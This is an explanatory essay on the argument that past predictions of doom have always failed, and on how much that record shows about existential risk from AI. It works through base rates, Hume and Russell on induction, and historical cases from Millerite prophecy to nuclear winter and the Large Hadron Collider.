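# The argument that predictions of doom have always been wrong, and how much it shows about existential risk

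## The argument and who uses it

The track-record argument is that a warning of catastrophe deserves little belief because such warnings have always failed. People who warn that humanity may come to an end often hear it in reply. Sceptics now use it mainly against the fear that artificial intelligence (AI) will escape human control and kill everyone. Earlier sceptics used it against warnings about nuclear war, overpopulation and environmental damage.

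The warnings concern existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A war that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors could rebuild. The argument against these warnings is inductive, meaning that it draws a conclusion about an unobserved case from observed ones. Someone reasons this way when they expect Friday's bus to be late because it was late from Monday to Thursday. True premises make an inductive conclusion more likely but do not guarantee it. The argument is different from the Carter-Leslie "doomsday argument", which estimates humanity's future from a person's birth rank among all the humans who will ever live. Andreas Mogensen's *Doomsday rings twice* examines an argument derived from that one.

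### Against warnings about AI

Sarah Guo, founder of the venture capital firm Conviction, gave about the shortest version of the argument on a panel released as the podcast episode DealBook Summit's *The A.I. Revolution* (2024). She called apocalyptic fears "quite typical when you look at technology historically" and cited trains and electricity as things people had once "considered the end of the world". Her history is loose. Victorian doctors speculated in medical journals that the jolting and speed of railway travel drove passengers mad, and New Yorkers in the 1880s rightly feared the overhead electric wires, which killed people, but neither group was predicting the end of the world.

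Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI who then worked at Meta, listed past fears about new technology at a public debate in Toronto in June 2023. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, the motion was that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio spoke for it, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell spoke against it. LeCun said that Socrates opposed writing because people would lose their memory, that the Catholic Church opposed the printing press because it would lose control of dogma, and that people once thought passengers would be unable to breathe in a train going at 50 kilometres an hour. When Bengio called AI unprecedented because it could design improved copies of itself, LeCun answered that people had made the same argument about computers fifty years before.

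At the VivaTech fair in June 2026, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he again recalled how the Church and the Ottoman Empire resisted the printing press, which went on to bring mass literacy, the Enlightenment and the end of feudalism. The example is odd for his purpose, because the Church feared for its control of doctrine and then lost much of that control, so its prediction was correct. Others have added coffee to the list, arguing that people once worried about it and it turned out to be safe.

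A cluster of such pieces appeared in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a former employee of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, dismissed that scenario but granted that some of what Coxon said was true. A week later George Pitcher (2026), a columnist and Anglican priest, appealed to the record of failed predictions in *AI alarmism is all too human*. "The tech timeline is littered with such apocalyptic warnings," he wrote. Like LeCun, he cited Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old press cuttings of alarm about new inventions. One of his examples is the failed prediction that SATAN, a network-security tool of the early internet, would bring fraud and chaos to the financial markets.

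In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) compares the claim that AI has a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity in the next decade with alarms from the past century. After the First World War, a British prime minister expected the next war to wipe out European civilisation. After the Second, H. G. Wells announced that "the end of everything we call life is close at hand". In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a prominent scholar of international relations, saw the world moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war and did not believe anything could prevent it. *The Fate of the Earth*, a best-seller of 1982, told readers that they would soon have to choose between a "final coma" and ridding the earth of nuclear weapons. Neither happened, and the Cold War ended with scarcely a shot fired. On Mueller's account, the alarmists then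 turned to Japan, China, international terrorism and finally AI.

Some of Mueller's quotations are weaker evidence than others, because the diplomat Joseph Grew and the historian Arnold Toynbee, whom he also cites, expected another great war, not the end of humanity. His stronger point is that newer warnings are harder to discredit. Morgenthau did not hedge, so every further year of peace made him less credible. But someone who puts the risk from AI at 10 percent can look back after ten quiet years and, as Mueller puts it, proclaim that they were "90 percent right".

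Michael Shermer (2026) summarizes the argument in the subtitle of *AI Apocalypse Redux*, a December article in the magazine *Skeptic*: "Why the end of the world is always near but never here". He opens with a series of breakdowns in November, including outages at Microsoft and several large banks and a halt to flights across the United States. Some people suspected a single hidden enemy or an out-of-control AI. Shermer finds separate, mundane causes, such as a software bug and a network that overloaded during router upgrades, though he accepts that AI has made hackers more effective. He adds to the usual argument a theory that people see looming disaster so readily because they evolved to prefer false alarms to missed dangers.

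### Older targets

People used the argument before AI became a concern. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists generations of popular fears about industrial technology, from nuclear war, pollution and overpopulation to global warming and AI. With each new fear, sceptics had more failed predictions to cite. The economist Julian Simon pointed to earlier scares about scarcity when he disputed the biologist Paul Ehrlich's warnings about population and resources. In 1980 they bet on the prices of five metals over the next decade, and Simon won. Mueller used failed nuclear forecasts to argue against nuclear alarm in *Atomic Obsession* (2010), well before he wrote about AI.

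James A. Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, applies the population and resource cases to AI in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*. He recalls that the *New Republic* wrote in 1964 that the world had entered an age of famine, and says an age of obesity came instead. Writers of the early 1970s thought the earth could not sustain 4 billion people, but it now has 8 billion. He also cites peak oil and the energy crisis. He counts as another failure one pundit's warning in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions in a short time, although a pandemic did follow and, by Lewis's figure, killed 7 million people in three years.

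People have also used the argument against warnings about climate change. A columnist in The Spectator Australia's *No sacred cows* calls the people who warn about AI "the new Jeremiahs" and remarks that they turned up just as "the bottom fell out of the market for climate alarmism". He also thinks that AI with general, human-like abilities is a long way off, which is a reason for doubt that does not depend on the record of past predictions. Few people who use the track-record argument rely on it alone.

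People who use the argument also disagree about whether warnings of nuclear war count as failed predictions. Mueller treats nuclear war as the leading example of a disaster that never came, and writes of "supposedly civilization-ending" weapons. Lewis considers it the one technological danger that really was existential, and sees the later scares as imitations of it.

### Three versions

Remarks of the form "they have always been wrong" cover three pieces of reasoning, and these rest on different facts.

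The event version of the argument rests on the fact that nothing has ever destroyed humanity. A *Wall Street Journal* column reprinted in the Greek newspaper To Vima comes close to a pure example. Its writer says humanity "(so far) has survived the atom bomb", along with selective breeding, genetic engineering and its own pollution. This version doesn't depend on whether anybody predicted that these things would be fatal.

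The prediction version is based on the failure of past predictions of catastrophe. It is the most common form of the argument, and most of the people above use it. Lewis puts it directly, calling AI "the latest in a series of panics" and saying the earlier ones all proved wrong.

The forecaster version is based on the unreliability of the people who issue such warnings. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (September 2026), Philip Ball applies it to people who work in AI. He writes that "most of their predictions have been wrong" and that their jobs make them less rather than more reliable as commentators. If he is right, their reassurances are less reliable too.

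The three versions of the argument rest on different evidence. If nobody had ever predicted the end of the world, the event version would be just as strong, but the prediction version would have no evidence. If the researchers who now worry about AI turned out to have an excellent record on other questions, the forecaster version would fail against them, but other people's failed prophecies would still support the prediction version. In practice, writers switch between versions. Mueller speaks of "cosmic alarmists" as if they were a single party that moves from cause to cause. This turns a list of failed predictions into a charge against the people making predictions today, even though Wells, who died in 1946, and Morgenthau, who died in 1980, are not among them.

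### Base rates and evidence

The political scientist Ryan Briggs set out the prediction version more carefully than most in *The AI messiah* (2022). He published it on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that takes the risk from AI seriously, so he was addressing the people he doubted. He asked readers to imagine a man who says that God is coming to earth, perhaps in 100 or 200 years but perhaps in 20. If people have prepared, they will have heaven on earth, and if they have not, they will all die or worse. Briggs held that most arguments for spending heavily on AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, have this form. He gave such arguments "very close to zero weight", mostly because of "simple base rate reasoning". Humanity has heard many such claims, he argued, and so far all of them have been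 wrong.

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred within a reference class, and a reference class is the set of past cases with which someone compares a new one. The weather gives an easy example. Suppose that in some town it rains on 20 days out of 100. With nothing else to go on, a resident should put the chance of rain today at 20 percent, which is odds of 1 to 4. At breakfast she sees dark clouds. Such clouds appear on 80 percent of the mornings before rain and on 20 percent of the mornings before a dry day, so they are four times as probable if rain is coming as if it is not. That number, four, is the likelihood ratio of the evidence. Multiplying the odds by it gives

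1/4 × 4 = 1, or even odds,

and the chance of rain rises to 50 percent. Counting days gives the same result. Of the 20 wet days 16 begin with dark clouds, and so do 16 of the 80 dry ones, which makes 32 cloudy mornings, half of them followed by rain.

The answer depends on the reference class as well as the clouds. If it is November, and half of November days in this town are wet, the resident does better to start from even odds. The same clouds then raise the odds of rain to 4 to 1, or 80 percent.

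Briggs took past announcements of a god-like arrival as his reference class and found a base rate of zero. The technical reasons for worrying about AI are evidence to weigh against that base rate, and a defender of the warning has to show that they have a large likelihood ratio or that the class is the wrong one. Briggs allowed that other people choose other reference classes or find the specific arguments about AI compelling. He said he was pointing out a similarity in form, without addressing the content of those arguments. When a commenter pressed him on the class, he defined it as claims that a god-like creature may come soon and will bring heaven or ruin depending on how people prepare. This is narrower than all claims of great change and wider than claims about one kind of technology. Surveys of experts would not have changed his mind much, because he thought that deferring to the experts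 within a community of believers would have misled people in the past.

*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a post on the blog Cold Button Issues, responded to Briggs and restated his argument more bluntly, as the claim that people who predict an imminent apocalypse will make fools of themselves, like everyone who did so before. In the comments, Briggs maintained that warnings about AI resemble messianic prophecy, and called the resemblance "at minimum an exceptional coincidence".

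The likelihood ratio also applies to Mueller's joke about being 90 percent right. Humanity is certain to survive AI for the next ten years if AI poses no danger, and has a 90 percent chance of surviving if the 10 percent forecast is correct. Survival is therefore 0.9 times as probable on the forecast as on the view that there is no danger, so ten years without disaster should shift a reasonable person's belief only a little. The same ten years would count much more against Morgenthau, who thought disaster was unavoidable.

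Some people who take the danger from AI seriously still give the track-record argument some weight. A writer who goes by Max TK discussed it in *Memetic Judo #1*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many members fear that AI will end in catastrophe. In his version, predictions of human extinction have never been correct, so claims of existential risk are generally incorrect or dubious. He set out to rebut this argument but called it "technically a valid (yet, I argue, weak) point", an induction that naively extends a historical trend, and warned that nobody can refute it just by finding a false premise. By "valid" he means that the record is some evidence. In logic, an argument is valid only if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and no induction meets that standard.

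## Its logical form, and why it is weak evidence but not a fallacy

People who use the track-record argument seldom state it in full. Mueller lists a century of failed alarms, turns to AI, and leaves his readers to draw the inference. The three versions are written out below as they apply to the warning about AI, with the conclusion on the last line of each.

The event version:

1. Nothing has ever destroyed humanity.
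2. AI is a danger of the same kind as those humanity has already come through.
3. Therefore AI will not destroy humanity.

The prediction version:

1. People have often predicted that something would destroy humanity.
2. All of those predictions have turned out false.
3. The warning about AI is another prediction of the same kind.
4. Therefore the warning about AI is false.

The forecaster version:

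1. The people who warn about AI have made many other predictions.
2. Most of those predictions have turned out false.
3. The warning about AI is one more prediction from the same people.
4. Therefore the warning about AI is false.

A conclusion about AI follows only with the premise that AI is like the earlier cases, which is the premise people most often leave out.

None of the three arguments is deductively valid, because an argument of the same form can have true premises and a false conclusion. A commenter on *Memetic Judo #1* mentioned a good example. In the seventeenth century Pierre de Fermat stated that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. For more than 300 years, everyone who claimed to have a general proof was wrong. Andrew Wiles claimed to have one in 1993, but it had a gap. In 1994 he repaired the gap and claimed a proof again. By then the record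 of failure was longer than ever, but the conclusion that he had failed too was false.

A sceptic can make the prediction version valid by replacing its second premise with "all predictions that something will destroy humanity are false". But nobody knows that the new premise is true. It covers predictions about the future as well as the past, so anyone who doubts the conclusion about AI will doubt the premise for the same reason.

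### Strength without validity

*Memetic Judo #1* calls the argument valid but weak. The more exact term is inductive strength, which is how probable the premises make the conclusion. Unlike validity, it comes in degrees. An argument with a little inductive strength is not a fallacy unless someone presents it as proof.

A small calculation shows how a record of failure can count. Suppose someone thinks that warnings of a certain kind come true either one time in ten or one time in a hundred, and finds the two rates equally likely. For this person, the chance that the next warning is right is the average of the two, 5.5 percent. They then learn that 20 such warnings have all failed. The probability of 20 failures in a row is

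0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12 if one warning in ten comes true, and

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82 if one in a hundred does.

The failures are almost seven times as probable on the lower rate, so confidence in that rate should rise from 50 to 87 percent. The chance that the next warning is right falls to

0.13 × 10% + 0.87 × 1% ≈ 2.2%.

The numbers are invented, and the rule of succession, an older formula for the same purpose, would give a different answer. The calculation also assumes that a correct warning would appear in the record, which is doubtful for warnings of extinction. With those reservations, the premises of the prediction version make its conclusion more probable. The event version works the same way, because a long run of years without disaster is more probable if the yearly danger is small.

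The forecaster version is harder to assess, because people can be wrong most of the time and still be worth listening to. A racing tipster who picks one horse in each race of 20 equally matched horses, and is right one time in four, is usually wrong, but a horse's chance of winning rises from 5 to 25 percent once he has picked it. Philip Ball's complaint that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong is therefore incomplete until someone compares their record with guesswork. Even if they do no better than guesswork, their warnings are no evidence either way, and listeners should believe whatever they would have believed without them, which might still be that AI is dangerous.

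### What Hume and Russell add

David Hume, in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), asked what justifies any inference from past to future. Logic alone cannot rule out that the sun will not rise tomorrow, because the supposition involves no contradiction. Experience cannot rule it out either, since arguing that the future will resemble the past because it always has assumes the conclusion. Hume still thought people should learn from experience, and said that only "a fool or madman" would dispute its authority.

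Hume's problem of induction applies as much to inductive arguments for fearing AI as to the track-record argument. *Memetic Judo #1* borrows one such argument from Connor Leahy, who compares technologies by their "blast radius". A sword can do more damage than a club, gunpowder more than a sword, and a nuclear arsenal could level many cities. Leahy infers that some later technology will be able to destroy everything on earth.

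Hume's examples are more useful for showing what an induction from a trend assumes, including that the observed cases are a fair sample. He wrote that eggs look alike, but nobody expects them all to taste the same after trying one. Old press cuttings about needless alarm are a poor sample for a different reason, because people chose them knowing that the alarm had proved needless.

The induction also assumes that the new case is comparable with the old ones. Bread has nourished people in the past, but the next loaf may be, in Hume's words, "only in appearance similar". The fear that rail passengers would be unable to breathe and the fear that machines will escape human control both concern a new technology, but that does not show that they are alike in anything that affects the outcome.

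Finally, the process that produced the trend has to continue unchanged. Hume wrote that past experience becomes useless if people suspect that the course of nature may change. *Memetic Judo #1* gives the example of horses and mules in the United States, whose numbers have fallen back below 10 million. A farmer who extended the earlier trend would have missed the effect of tractors and cars.

Bertrand Russell's chicken is a famous example of a trend that ended abruptly. In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Russell wrote that the man who has fed the chicken every day of its life "at last wrings its neck instead". In a later version, from the textbook chapter *the problem of induction*, the chicken collects data for a year, calculates a high probability of being fed, and dies on Christmas morning. The chapter uses the story to show that a pattern can hold for a long time and still mislead.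 Russell made the more pointed comment that "more refined views as to the uniformity of nature" would have helped the chicken.

The chicken was wrong to infer from its daily feedings that it was safe, because a farmer who means to eat a chicken feeds it every day, and so does a farmer who keeps it as a pet. Each feeding is equally probable in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is one, and even a thousand feedings are no evidence of which farmer the chicken has. The same test applies to the sceptics' examples. Trains would have turned out harmless to their passengers' lungs whether or not AI is dangerous, so that case bears on AI at most indirectly, as evidence of how often people raise false alarms about new technology.

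In the chapter *On Induction*, Russell argued that the more often two things have occurred together, and never apart, the more likely they are to occur together next time. With enough cases the probability approaches certainty without reaching it, and "probability is all we ought to seek". He thought that experience could neither prove nor disprove this principle, and that people must accept it on its "intrinsic evidence" or give up all expectations about the future. *How Not to Know the Principle of Induction* argues that his justification fails. Philosophers still dispute this, but the dispute favours neither side of the debate about AI, since both need the principle.

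Russell also pointed out that a probability is always relative to certain data. Someone who had seen a great many white swans, and knew nothing else relevant, could soundly argue that all swans were probably white. The existence of black swans does not show that this was a bad argument. Someone who also knew that colour varies a great deal within many animal species should be less confident. In the same way, a disaster caused by AI would not prove that the sceptics had misread the record of failed predictions. But a sceptic who has heard the technical reasons for concern has more data than the record, and can't keep using a probability based on the record alone.

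### How much to conclude

No number of failed predictions can prove that a new warning is false. Some people draw that conclusion anyway. In a CSIS article, Lewis calls the idea that AI is an existential threat "nonsense with no basis in fact" and then lists earlier panics.

Someone who has only the record to go on can conclude that a new warning is probably false, if the record is long and fair and the cases are comparable. However, this conclusion contradicts fewer warnings than it seems to. A person who accepts the 10 percent forecast that Mueller mocks already believes that AI probably won't wipe out humanity. To disagree with her, a sceptic has to argue that the chance is far below 10 percent, not just that disaster is unlikely.

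The more modest conclusion is that the warning needs more evidence than usual. The dark clouds that raised a 20 percent chance of rain to even odds would do much less in a desert town where it rains on one day in a hundred, raising the odds only from 1:99 to 4:99, or about a 4 percent chance. To reach even odds there, a resident would need evidence 99 times as probable before rain as before a dry day, a demanding standard that good evidence can meet.

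The psychologist Steven Pinker has stated something like this conclusion. *Harvard psychologist*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that he compared the fear of annihilation by AI to the Y2K bug, the 1990s worry that computers would crash at the turn of the millennium. He granted that the Y2K panic does not make every warning a false alarm, but said it is a reminder that "we are vulnerable to techno-apocalyptic delusions". That reminder is a reason to examine the warning about AI closely, but Pinker needs his other arguments to show that the warning is another Y2K. In *the doomers were right*, the blogger algon33 imagines a sceptic who similarly wants people to be "extremely wary" of calls to halt a new technology because so many earlier ones came to nothing.

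The premises support this demand for more evidence better than they support either stronger conclusion, because the demand still makes sense after people have looked at the specific case. *Memetic Judo #1* similarly treats the record as a rule of thumb for people who have not yet examined the evidence. Pinker gives another reason for modesty when he argues that risk assessments fail for highly improbable events in complex systems, since nobody can replay history thousands of times and count the outcomes. He was criticizing people who estimate the probability of apocalypse, but the problem applies equally to a sceptic who puts that probability near zero.

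### The coffeepocalypse

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks that the argument in its most common form has no strength at all. His essay, released in audio as Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024), responds to a social media thread. As he summarised it, the thread's argument was that coffee turned out to be safe, so AI will too. His parody was that someone once wrongly thought halibut were not a kind of fish, so AI is also a kind of fish.

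The parody works because both arguments go from one person's mistake to a conclusion about something unrelated. It is less fair to people who have a general rule in mind, and Alexander tried to find one for them. One candidate is that most technologies do not go wrong, but these people also cite overpopulation and global cooling, which are not technologies. Another is that the world never ends, but those two scares were about mass death rather than extinction, and mass death does happen, as his examples of the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS show. They are weaker examples of successful prediction, since hardly anyone foresaw AIDS before it began to spread.

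Alexander then noticed that his own side argues in much the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns about AI, likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Alexander had found this a helpful lesson in humility, but he realised that a hostile listener could paraphrase it as "one thing turned out to be possible, so superintelligent AI is possible too". He therefore looked for an interpretation that would make both arguments reasonable.

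He considered whether each example might be an existence proof, a single case that shows something can happen. The coffee example would then show that a widespread fear can be mistaken, and the Rutherford example would show that a confident expert can be. But an existence proof refutes only people who claim to be certain, and few do. One case also doesn't oblige anyone to be much humbler, just as someone who doubts they will win the lottery need not change their mind because somebody else once won.

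Another possibility is that the coffee story is meant to trigger a heuristic, or rule of thumb. It reminds readers of the panics over marijuana and violent video games, and suggests that fears often come to nothing. Alexander replied with a list of dangers that people took too lightly, including tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. He argued that before anyone can use the rule, they have to show that needless panics are more common than neglected dangers. He thought the prospects of showing this were somewhere between "nobody has done it" and "impossible in principle".

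Alexander makes the same complaint about arguments from bias, and it applies to Shermer's evolutionary theory of false alarms. Alexander would answer that people also tend to ignore threats that are frightening to think about or expensive to fix. In Shermer's example, an early human ancestor hears a rustle in the grass that may be the wind or a predator. She can't use his theory to work out which it is, and by his own account she is right to move away.

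Alexander's most sympathetic reading treats the coffee story as one piece of evidence among many. Someone who predicts that Russia will win its war in Ukraine might mention that it has good tanks, which proves nothing by itself but may fairly contribute to a larger case. How much it should count depends on how the speaker found it. If war has a hundred aspects and the speaker searched for one that favoured Russia, listeners learn only that Russia is ahead in at least one of them, which they could have guessed. If the speaker had picked the aspect at random, it would be slightly stronger evidence. The coffee story seems to have been found by such a search, and everyone already knew that some fears had been groundless, so Alexander concluded that the story "proves literally nothing".

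He added that the fear of coffee was not foolish. Monarchs had worried that coffee houses would lead to revolution, and people who met in them did help to organise the Glorious Revolution in England and the French Revolution. He said he still did not understand why intelligent people find the argument convincing, and asked readers to tell him when he used a similar argument.

He has since come close. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, lists occasions since 2019 when Pinker doubted that AI would get much more intelligent. In 2022, for example, they disagreed about whether larger models would get over GPT-3's trouble with simple sums, such as adding one trophy to two. GPT-4 could do these sums, and by October 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Alexander also extrapolates from the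 trend, arguing that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the models will pass humans.

The list of Pinker's mistakes is a forecaster argument, and an opponent compiled it. It is still stronger evidence than the coffee story, because the failed predictions were Pinker's own and concerned the same question he and Alexander are arguing about now. Most of its strength comes from the similarity between the old and new cases, and sceptics about AI risk could improve their own argument by citing failed predictions that closely resemble current ones.

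### From one example to a survey

Most of Alexander's objections to the coffee story have little force against a complete survey of past warnings. In the calculation above, a single failed warning would lower the chance that the next one is right only from 5.5 percent to 5.3 percent, while 20 failures lower it to 2.2 percent. Hume was puzzled that people draw a conclusion from a hundred instances that they would not draw from just one, even though the instances are all alike. Probability theory offers a partial answer. Each case slightly favours one estimate of the underlying rate over another, and the likelihood ratios multiply. This assumes that there is a stable rate, so it does not solve Hume's deeper problem.

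A survey could also deal with the charge of selection bias if its compilers chose the rule for including cases before looking at the outcomes. It would then include warnings about tobacco and leaded petrol along with those about coffee. Alexander's doubt that anyone could do this is reasonable for fears of every kind, which are too many and too vague to list, but less convincing for explicit predictions of human extinction, which are far fewer and easier to recognise.

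One of his remarks does apply to a survey. People usually have much better evidence about whether a particular thing is dangerous than how warnings about other things turned out. If a botanist can identify a mushroom, nobody decides whether it is poisonous by looking up how often past warnings about food were correct. A good survey would provide a starting probability, and specific evidence could still change it a lot.

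The sceptics' lists fall short of a survey of this kind. Palladium's list comes closer than the coffee thread because it covers several fears about industrial technology. But it includes only fears that were popular enough for everyone to remember, and one of them, nuclear war, could still come true.

Malcolm and Simone Collins, in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Safety Arguments*, look at both accurate and inaccurate predictions of doom and ask what the mistaken ones had in common, including whether the people who raised the alarm had practical solutions to offer. This is a better method than listing failures, but it gives up the premise that such predictions have always been wrong. A sceptic who adopts it has to show that the warning about AI resembles the false alarms more than the true ones, which requires examining the warning itself.

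## What past predictions of catastrophe said and what happened

The prediction version of the argument depends on the premise that all past predictions of catastrophe turned out false. Many of the predictions on the sceptics' lists did fail, but others came partly true, have deadlines that are still decades away, or describe the effects of a nuclear war that has not happened.

### Dates for the end of the world

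Religious prophecies are the clearest failures, because some of them named a day. William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher in New York State, calculated from the Book of Daniel that Christ would return between March 1843 and March 1844. When that year ended, his movement settled on 22 October 1844, and thousands of believers waited in vain. Harold Camping, a Californian radio broadcaster, expected Christ's return in September 1994. He later announced that believers would rise to heaven on 21 May 2011 and that God would destroy the world five months afterwards. A prediction that believers would ascend in September 2025 spread on social media and also failed.

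The predictions in this group were all wrong, but the number of failures is weaker evidence than it looks. Camping got all his dates by reading the Bible in much the same way, so his later failures added little evidence to the first. Many believers also looked forward to the event. Palladium notes that Christian movements of this kind expected Christ to turn the world into a permanent utopia.

### The bomber and the next war

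In his Palladium essay, Ben Landau-Taylor finds no popular fear before the First World War that technology would destroy civilisation. Some Victorian intellectuals worried that coal would run out and industry would collapse, but the public took little notice. After 1918, the fear that another war would destroy civilisation became widespread.

The British prime minister Mueller quotes on this subject is Stanley Baldwin, who was between terms in November 1932 when he told the House of Commons that bombing in the next war would mean that "European civilisation is wiped out, as it will be". Clement Attlee, then an opposition MP, was more guarded in a debate the same year, saying that civilisation would perish "unless air warfare is restrained". T. A. Rickard, a historian of mining, feared the general growth of destructive power, without naming a particular weapon.

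In the Second World War, bombers burned London, Dresden and Tokyo. By Landau-Taylor's figures, the war killed about 7 percent of Europe's people, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War of the seventeenth century, and aircraft, tanks and other new weapons probably caused less than a tenth of the deaths. Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki had more inhabitants than before the war within about a decade.

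Baldwin was therefore wrong that civilisation would end, but he correctly predicted a great war in which aircraft would destroy cities. A listener who believed him in 1932 would have been better prepared for the next thirteen years than one who dismissed him as an alarmist.

### Famine and scarcity

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia killed perhaps a few million people in that decade. The world's population has more than doubled since he wrote, and food production has grown faster. This is one of the sceptics' best examples because Ehrlich had studied the question and was still wrong by a factor of about a hundred.

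*The Limits to Growth* (1972) is a weaker example because its deadline, 2072, has not passed. The report, by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used a computer model of population, industry, food, resources and pollution. It concluded that if growth continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, and that population and industry would then probably fall sharply.

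Critics usually quote a table in the book instead. It lists how long known reserves of various materials would last if consumption kept growing exponentially, and gives 9 years for gold and 20 for petroleum. Both periods ended long ago, and companies still extract plenty of each. The book did not present these figures as forecasts, and it included a column that assumed reserves five times as large. But readers who took the table as a warning of imminent shortage were badly misled, because companies look for new deposits when they need them, which increases known reserves.

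The book's other theme was pollution, which Landau-Taylor considers mostly solved, thanks to air scrubbers, better landfills and similar technology. That fairly describes most wealthy countries, but not Delhi or Lahore.

### Radiation and nuclear winter

In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard described a nuclear bomb with a jacket of cobalt, designed to produce fallout that would stay lethal for years instead of days. Many people came to fear that a nuclear war would poison the whole earth. Nobody ever built a cobalt bomb, and Landau-Taylor calls worldwide poisoning unrealistic because the weather spreads fallout too unevenly to cover the globe.

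Nuclear winter was a prominent prediction of catastrophe in the 1980s. The theory is that burning cities would send up huge amounts of black smoke, which sunlight would heat and lift into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the rain clouds, in a process called self-lofting. Rain could not wash the smoke out there, so it would shade and cool the ground for months or years and ruin harvests. Early estimates had temperatures in the middle of continents falling by as much as 70 degrees Fahrenheit (Zimmer 1992).

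Both predictions are conditional. Szilard and the nuclear winter scientists described what would happen if somebody used certain weapons, and nobody has. Decades without a nuclear winter are therefore not evidence against the theory, just as the fact that a house has never caught fire is not evidence that it wouldn't burn. A sceptic who wants to count nuclear winter as a false alarm has to show that the science is wrong.

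Landau-Taylor writes that activist scientists devised the nuclear winter models to frighten world leaders, and that the models failed two tests. One came in 1991, when retreating Iraqi troops set fire to hundreds of oil wells in Kuwait. The astronomer Carl Sagan, a leading proponent of nuclear winter, had warned that smoke from such fires might reach the upper atmosphere and damage harvests in Asia. Hobbs and Radke used two aircraft to study the smoke that May and June. Very little of it rose to the stratosphere, harvests in Asia were not damaged, and Sagan later admitted his mistake.

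His prediction about Kuwait was wrong, but that failure is weaker evidence about burning cities. The wells burned as separate fires in a desert, while the theory of nuclear winter depends on fires merging into a single firestorm with a powerful updraught.

The other test came in August 2017, when wildfires in western Canada pushed smoke into the stratosphere. Landau-Taylor says the smoke cleared much faster than the nuclear winter models predicted. Yu, Toon and colleagues (2019), in *Black carbon lofts wildfire smoke high into the stratosphere*, tracked it with satellites and balloons and compared their observations with a climate model. Within two months the smoke had risen from 12 to 23 kilometres because sunlight heated the soot in it. Scientists had predicted this self-lofting in the 1980s.

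The smoke lasted about 150 days, compared with 250 in a standard run of the model, so Landau-Taylor is right that it cleared sooner. However, that run left out the chemical reactions that destroy organic particles, and Yu and colleagues estimated that the smoke was 98 percent organic matter and only 2 percent soot. Smoke from burning cities should contain much more soot, which those reactions do not destroy. Most earlier studies of nuclear winter left out the organic matter because researchers assumed it would vanish quickly, but in this case it lasted longer than they had assumed.

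Owen Brian Toon, who co-wrote the study, concluded in *Analysis of wildfire smoke will help calibrate climate models* (2019) that a nuclear winter might be somewhat shorter than the models had suggested. He and his co-author Alan Robock have worked on nuclear winter for decades, so they are hardly neutral, but the satellite measurements do not depend on their opinions. The fires confirmed one step of the theory on a small scale, but they could not show how much soot a burning city would produce or whether the soot would rise to 50 kilometres, as the models predict.

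Scientists still disagree on those questions. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review ordered by the US Congress, found large uncertainties at every step from the explosions to the harvests. Its committee noted that many older studies assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, more than countries now have, and it proposed 2,000 for a future large-scale scenario. It also found that nobody has good data on how much material in modern cities could burn or how much soot that would produce. The committee did no modelling of its own and did not choose between the rival estimates.

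Ross (2025) writes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that most researchers agree the world would cool substantially if enough soot reached the upper atmosphere, but disagree about whether it would get there. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to expect severe effects, while those at the US nuclear weapons laboratories tend to doubt them. Landau-Taylor suspects the first group's motives, and Ross suspects the second's. Both suspicions may be justified, but they don't show how high the soot would rise.

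Landau-Taylor is more convincing when he says that the public has stopped worrying about nuclear winter and that experts do not agree it would end civilisation. But research has revived. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027, and Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) collects papers from a June workshop in Stockholm. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), which announced a lecture by Toon in October, gives a range of estimated deaths from none to the entire population of the earth. With a range that wide, nobody can yet count nuclear winter as a false alarm or a correct warning.

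### The Large Hadron Collider

In 2008, a man in Hawaii who had worked in nuclear medicine sued to stop the European physics laboratory CERN from switching on its new particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider. He argued that it might create a black hole that would swallow the earth. CERN replied that cosmic rays have struck the earth with greater energy for billions of years without destroying it. The collider started a few months after the lawsuit, in September, and has since produced enormous numbers of collisions.

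In this case, somebody proposed a physical mechanism for the end of the world, and the supposed cause then occurred. The sceptics' lists contain few other cases like it. But the relevant specialists agreed beforehand that the fear was groundless, so anyone who followed expert opinion would have got the right answer without looking at earlier failed prophecies.

### Landau-Taylor's life cycle

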